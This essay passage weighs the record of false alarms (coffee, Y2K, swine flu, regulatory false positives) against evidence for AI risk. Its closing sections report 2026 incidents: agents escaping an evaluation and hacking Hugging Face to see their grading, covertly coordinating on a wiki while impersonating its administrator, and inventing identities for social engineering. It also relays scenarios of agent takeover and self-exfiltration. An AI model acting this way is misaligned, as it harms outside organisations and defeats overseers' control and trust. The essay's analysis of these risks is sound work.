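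Other old fears look more accurate on inspection. In *The doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 invents a sceptic who recites the usual examples, then replies that the warnings came true: books weakened people's memories, as Socrates feared, and television and the internet harmed serious reading, as their critics feared. "Television destroyed people's ability to read complex works" is too strong, since many people still read them. But people often make the mistake of calling a warning false because they are glad that nobody heeded it. Books, for example, may well have made people worse at memorising, even though hardly anyone would give them up to get the skill back.

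Hansen and Tickner made a far more systematic check of how often governments had regulated something on a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. They collected 88 alleged cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of overregulation. Hansen and Tickner then compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific bodies, national agencies or, failing those, published research. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had already proposed defining a regulatory false positive as a case in which a government acted and later evidence gives at least "high confidence", 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was not there.

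| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, radon in houses |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones, red dye no. 2 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
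| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin |

Only 4 of the 88 cases qualified as false positives, including food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments neglected.

Their count doesn't support such a broad conclusion. They began with cases that critics had already called overreactions, so their sample leaves out warnings that nobody disputes and false alarms too minor for anyone to write about. You can't work out how often doctors are wrong by studying only the patients who sued. The sample does show that lists of famous panics are unreliable, since almost a third of the entries turned out to be real risks.

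Even the count of four depends on how a false alarm is defined. Coffee appears in the table because of a claimed link to pancreatic cancer, but Hansen and Tickner left it out of the four because no government had acted on the claim. Someone asking only whether alarms are true would count the autism scare as false. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 uncertain cases were also false, the total would be 47 of 88, or slightly more than half. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

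The category of real risks is also broad. It includes acid rain because acid rain damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although a government review found no known harm to most forests. Someone who predicted that forests everywhere would die would have been wrong, even though the risk was real.

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain of swine flu similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Health workers had vaccinated about 40 million of 200 million Americans when officials stopped the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner doubt that Ford's decision was plainly wrong, given what scientists knew and how many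 people might have died.

A warning can be reasonable even if nothing happens. If ten advisers each warn of a different danger, and each correctly says it has a 10 per cent chance of happening, we should expect about nine of the dangers not to happen. A historian who judged the advisers by outcomes alone would then record about nine false alarms and one success, though no adviser had made a mistake.

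### Y2K and the harms that people prevented

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the hardest of the familiar cases to classify as a true or false warning. Many programs stored years as two digits, so "00" could mean either 1900 or 2000, and programmers warned that banks, power grids and other systems might fail at the turn of the century. Governments and companies spent billions on repairs. Very little went wrong, and people have cited Y2K ever since as a panic over nothing.

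If the Y2K repairs prevented the failures, the warning was true. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten made this point by distinguishing prophecies from warnings. A prophecy that something will happen is wrong if it doesn't, but a warning that it will happen unless we act is not refuted if we act and it doesn't. One commenter complained that people who deny climate change dismiss the thinning of the ozone layer, like Y2K, as an expert scare that came to nothing. Ozone thinning is also on Hansen and Tickner's list, among the 28 real risks.

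Such mistakes could change the record a good deal. In the invented record of 100 warnings, harm followed 20 and nothing followed 80. If people had prevented the harm in 15 of those 80 cases, 35 of the warnings were true. A count that misses prevented harm makes warnings look less reliable than they are, and the error grows as people respond better to them.

But anyone whose forecast fails can say the disaster was prevented, so that claim needs evidence. For Y2K, the best evidence is what happened to those who did nothing. One commenter had expected serious damage because about half of small businesses, by his estimate a quarter of the economy, had made no preparations. They came through almost unharmed, and he still doesn't know why. Another commenter suggested that they used standard software that the makers had already fixed, or could do the work by hand for a while. The first wasn't fully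 persuaded, since even tiny firms have to send invoices and keep accounts. If the unprepared firms weren't protected in some way like this, some of the repairs elsewhere were probably unnecessary too.

The warnings also changed as the date approached. Early on, programmers said that systems would fail unless somebody repaired them, and they may have been right. By late 1999, after years of repairs, some people were still arguing, wrongly, that nobody had fixed the problem adequately, or could.

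## How much should the record count once there is direct evidence about AI?

The most careful defenders of the humility reading say that a prior is only where inquiry begins. If so, the importance of the record of past panics depends on how strong the later evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna starts with a 2 per cent probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, because she has read about many false alarms. Ben starts with 20 per cent, because he thinks of AI as a new species. Both then learn something that is ten times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. In odds, their new estimates are:

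$$\frac{2}{98} \times 10 = \frac{20}{98} \qquad\qquad \frac{20}{80} \times 10 = \frac{200}{80}$$

Anna now puts the probability of a catastrophe at about 17 per cent, and Ben puts it at about 71. Their priors still matter a great deal, since Ben now expects a catastrophe and Anna doesn't. But Anna can no longer dismiss the danger by pointing to coffee, because her 17 per cent already takes coffee into account. The table shows the results of stronger evidence.

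| Prior | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 100 | Likelihood ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |

Evidence can also lower someone's estimate of the danger. If Ben learned something that was ten times as probable if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, his estimate would fall from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent, close to where Anna began.

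Alexander remarked that one sampled case hardly matters beside everything else we know about danger. That is plainly right about coffee, because researchers have followed coffee drinkers for decades, and anyone who has read their results can judge the risk without knowing how often food scares are false. When he made the remark in 2024, the case about AI rested much more on argument, so the record of past scares mattered more.

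### A rule that is almost always right

Someone who has learned that most warnings are false may stop looking at the evidence. Alexander described this habit in an earlier essay, "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" (2022). In his example, a security guard at a pillow shop stops checking noises at night because they have always turned out to be the wind. His assumption that there are no robbers is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would be right just as often, and neither would ever catch a robber.

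In another of the essay's stories, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. When honest volcanologists warn her and nothing happens, she punishes them and promotes their rivals, who secretly consult a rock with the words "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. After five hundred years only the rivals are left, and the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

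Suppose the honest volcanologists give a warning before 90 per cent of eruptions and also in 5 per cent of quiet years. They are right in about 95 per cent of years and the rock is right in 99.9 per cent, so the queen thinks the rock is better. But the chance of an eruption is about 1.8 per cent after they give a warning, up from 0.1 per cent without any forecast. The queen learns nothing from the rock about the chance of an eruption because its message never changes.

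Alexander also worries about false confidence. If you are 99.9 per cent sure that a threat isn't real and several experts agree with you, you may become 99.999 per cent sure. But if the experts were using the same rule as you, you have learned nothing from them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the rock in a reply, *Rock is Strong*. He imagines a shaman who predicts hurricanes by throwing bones. Her warnings are no better than chance, and each one makes the tribe stop and tie down its belongings, so the tribe would do better with a rock that has "There won't be a hurricane" written on it. Even somewhat informative warnings can do more harm than good. If a forecaster's alarm means only a 2 per cent chance of a hurricane, a port that cancels its voyages every time may lose more than the storms would have destroyed.

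This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we should always act on a warning, but it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the islanders leave whenever the honest volcanologists warn them, they will evacuate about 56 times for each eruption they escape. That is worthwhile only if an eruption is more than 56 times as bad as an evacuation, which it clearly is when everyone would die. Mowshowitz accepts this and says the calculation looks very different for an existential risk such as unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A former lifeguard commented that about one check of the pool in 100,000 found somebody drowning, so a lifeguard who was right 99.999 per cent of the time would have let at least one child die.

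Mowshowitz also points out that a real guard, unlike a rock, can assume that a noise is the wind and still get up when he hears somebody smashing things. In the most sensible form of the humility reading, a person likewise starts with a low prior for danger from AI but would respond to direct evidence of it.

### Acting when nobody knows the odds

The guard knows that people rarely rob pillow shops, but nobody has comparable figures for AI, and some people find that uncertainty reassuring. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels, that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility like every other future, and that we should "take the plunge".

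In reply, Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens wanted, but we wouldn't conclude that they were harmless. If we listed a hundred things they might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion, we couldn't give "kill all humans" a probability of 1 per cent just because it was one of the hundred. We would have no reason to think the items were equally likely, and we could make any danger look small by adding more items. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent and complained that Cowen gave no number.

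Alexander is right that ignorance isn't a reason for calm, but his reply doesn't address a better point that Cowen made. Destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything keeps working, so people tend to become gloomier the longer they reason about the future. If that is true, we should expect to hear persuasive stories of doom whether or not AI is dangerous. Those stories should therefore barely change our estimates of the danger, and convincing Cowen would take another kind of evidence.

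People still have to decide what to do in the meantime. If a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a harm of size $H$ that has probability $p$, it is worth taking when

$$p \times H > C$$

A precaution that costs a thousandth as much as the harm it would prevent is worth taking if the probability of that harm is above 0.1 per cent. Someone who accepts the coffeepocalypse argument as a plea for humility and puts the risk from AI at 1 per cent could still support expensive precautions.

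Some of Alexander's readers objected that this is *Pascal's mugging*, an argument that uses enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability. It is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is worthwhile even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. In the mugging, an unarmed stranger threatens to torture a million people with magic unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the number of people until the harm multiplied by its tiny probability outweighs the loss of your wallet.

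One reader compared AI to asteroids. There is some chance that an asteroid will destroy the planet this year, but almost nobody builds a bunker. If we treated every possible doomsday as an infinite loss, we would have to spend all our resources on each one. He thought people in practice do this only for the doomsday they already believe in. Another reader replied that a 1 per cent chance is nothing like the threat in Pascal's mugging, because it comes true one time in a hundred. Astronomers track asteroids even though the chance of a planet-killer arriving soon is far below 1 per cent.

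The critic's best answer was that nobody knows whether the chance is 1 per cent. Asteroids have hit the Earth before, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. He suspected that people who can't justify their probability talk instead about how terrible the outcome would be.

This dispute is mostly about where the probability comes from. The deaths of all 8 billion people alive would be a finite harm. At a probability of one in a trillion, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of a life, which justifies almost nothing. At 1 per cent, it is 80 million lives. So the charge of Pascal's mugging fails against someone with good reasons for 1 per cent, but it works against someone whose only reason is that nobody can rule the disaster out. The charge is also harder to answer for people who count everyone who might live in the future, because more lives can make up for a smaller probability.

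The inequality also makes precautions look too attractive if $C$ leaves out what people would give up to take them. One reader complained that people who worry about AI ignore other dangers that powerful AI could reduce, such as cancer, climate change and car accidents. If a long pause delayed a cure for cancer, some people would die as a result. Another reader took the danger from AI seriously but couldn't think of any extreme response that would do more good than harm.

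### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2024, several of Alexander's readers thought there was no direct evidence for AI risk. One wrote that there was "zero proof of AGI being possible", let alone of the further steps to doom. Since then, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) have repeatedly broken their developers' rules. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments and did things nobody had authorised.

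The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This is strong evidence that a leading company can fail to contain its own agents, and that agents will attack an outside organisation to do better on a test. But the agents may only have been trying to get a better score, so the incident isn't evidence that they wanted power or would have resisted being switched off.

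In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together, although they were not supposed to communicate. Some posed as the site's administrator, in one case by registering his username with a near-identical Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word makes software sound like a person. That complaint is fair, but the agents caused the wiki's owner the same problem whatever they are called.

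A third incident took place while Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute was evaluating the security of some of the most advanced AI models. According to Moody, agents invented human identities and used them for social engineering, which means manipulating people instead of breaking into their computers. Like the false administrator on the wiki, this incident suggests that agents will deceive people when it helps with a task. But because it happened in a security evaluation, it may be weak evidence of how often agents would do the same in ordinary work.

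Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: AI systems become powerful enough to overpower people (50 per cent likely), systems that powerful act against their developers' wishes (20 per cent), and people fail to stop them (30 per cent). Multiplying these invented figures gives a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe. If these incidents raise the second probability to 80 per cent, the chance of catastrophe rises to 12 per cent. Even certainty that powerful systems would disobey would raise it only to 15 per cent, because the other two conditions would still have to be met.

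The incidents are weaker evidence about whether people would stop a more capable system. People discovered all three, which is mildly reassuring, but any undiscovered incident would be missing from the list. OpenAI also seems to have known about the wiki for months before it told the public.

### A warning with a date

Some sceptics see the reaction to these incidents as another round of a familiar panic. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of alarm about AI safety a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The triggers in September 2026 were the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Because such alarm recurs every year, there is good reason to give the next alarm little weight by itself. But the hack is still evidence,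 and still worth examining, however many alarms came before it.

In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano gave one of the most specific recent warnings. He invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. He later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and has recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals are in charge, and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die.

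Christiano also estimates a one in three chance that, unless development slows, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the chance of an actual takeover next year lower, at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

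Christiano's warning deserves more weight than a king's complaint about coffee, because he knows the technology and helped to build it. But he is judging something that has never happened, and his warning may rest partly on facts his listeners already know. If you raise your estimate of the risk because of the Hugging Face hack and then raise it again because Christiano is worried, you may be counting the hack twice.

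Unlike many warnings about AI, Christiano's has a date. But a year without a takeover would be little evidence against his view, since he gives that outcome a 90 per cent chance. If a sceptic puts next year's risk at 0.1 per cent, a year without a takeover is only about 1.1 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on Christiano's.

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Christiano's scenario plausible. In his version, a swarm of agents inside an AI company takes control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. He compares the start of this to the Hugging Face incident "on steroids". The comparison makes the first step easier to believe, but going from breaking into a company's computers to overthrowing a government would take agents much more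 capable than any involved in the incidents of 2026.

### Electricity, the internet and software engineers

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the strongest current argument for calm about AI based on the history of technology. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published it with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, even though both transformed society. They argue against the view of AI as something like a separate species.

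Their argument is much better than the coffee story, because it is about how powerful technologies change the world and includes a condition under which the comparison would stop working. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it".

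One of his reasons is a recent precedent from AI. In a later note, Narayanan recalls that people expected software output to explode and programmers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have now roughly reached that point, yet they still need programmers. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are much better off. Although he says the precedent is "no guarantee", Narayanan expects the same when AI takes over most tasks in AI research, because people will still do the work that is hard to specify.

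This is good evidence against a sudden economic upheaval, and it counts against forecasts like Christiano's so far as they depend on AI research speeding up very quickly. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents will obey. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a company's own evaluation, before slow adoption could hinder them. In a September 2026 essay on such cases, Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between people who see the incidents as failures of computer security and those who see a crisis in making AI do what people intend.

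Narayanan also thinks that the need for human workers helps people stay in control, because it gives them chances to notice what AI systems are doing. He thinks control could break down if companies let AI improve itself in a closed loop without people, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. He and Christiano therefore worry about the same development but disagree about how close it is. Häggström sees signs that OpenAI and Anthropic are on the verge of recursive self-improvement. Narayanan saw no such sign in a chart from Anthropic on how much of its work AI does. The highest level of automation on the chart was still at 0 per cent, and even that level seemed to him to mean AI doing whole tasks alone, which is well short of building its own successor.
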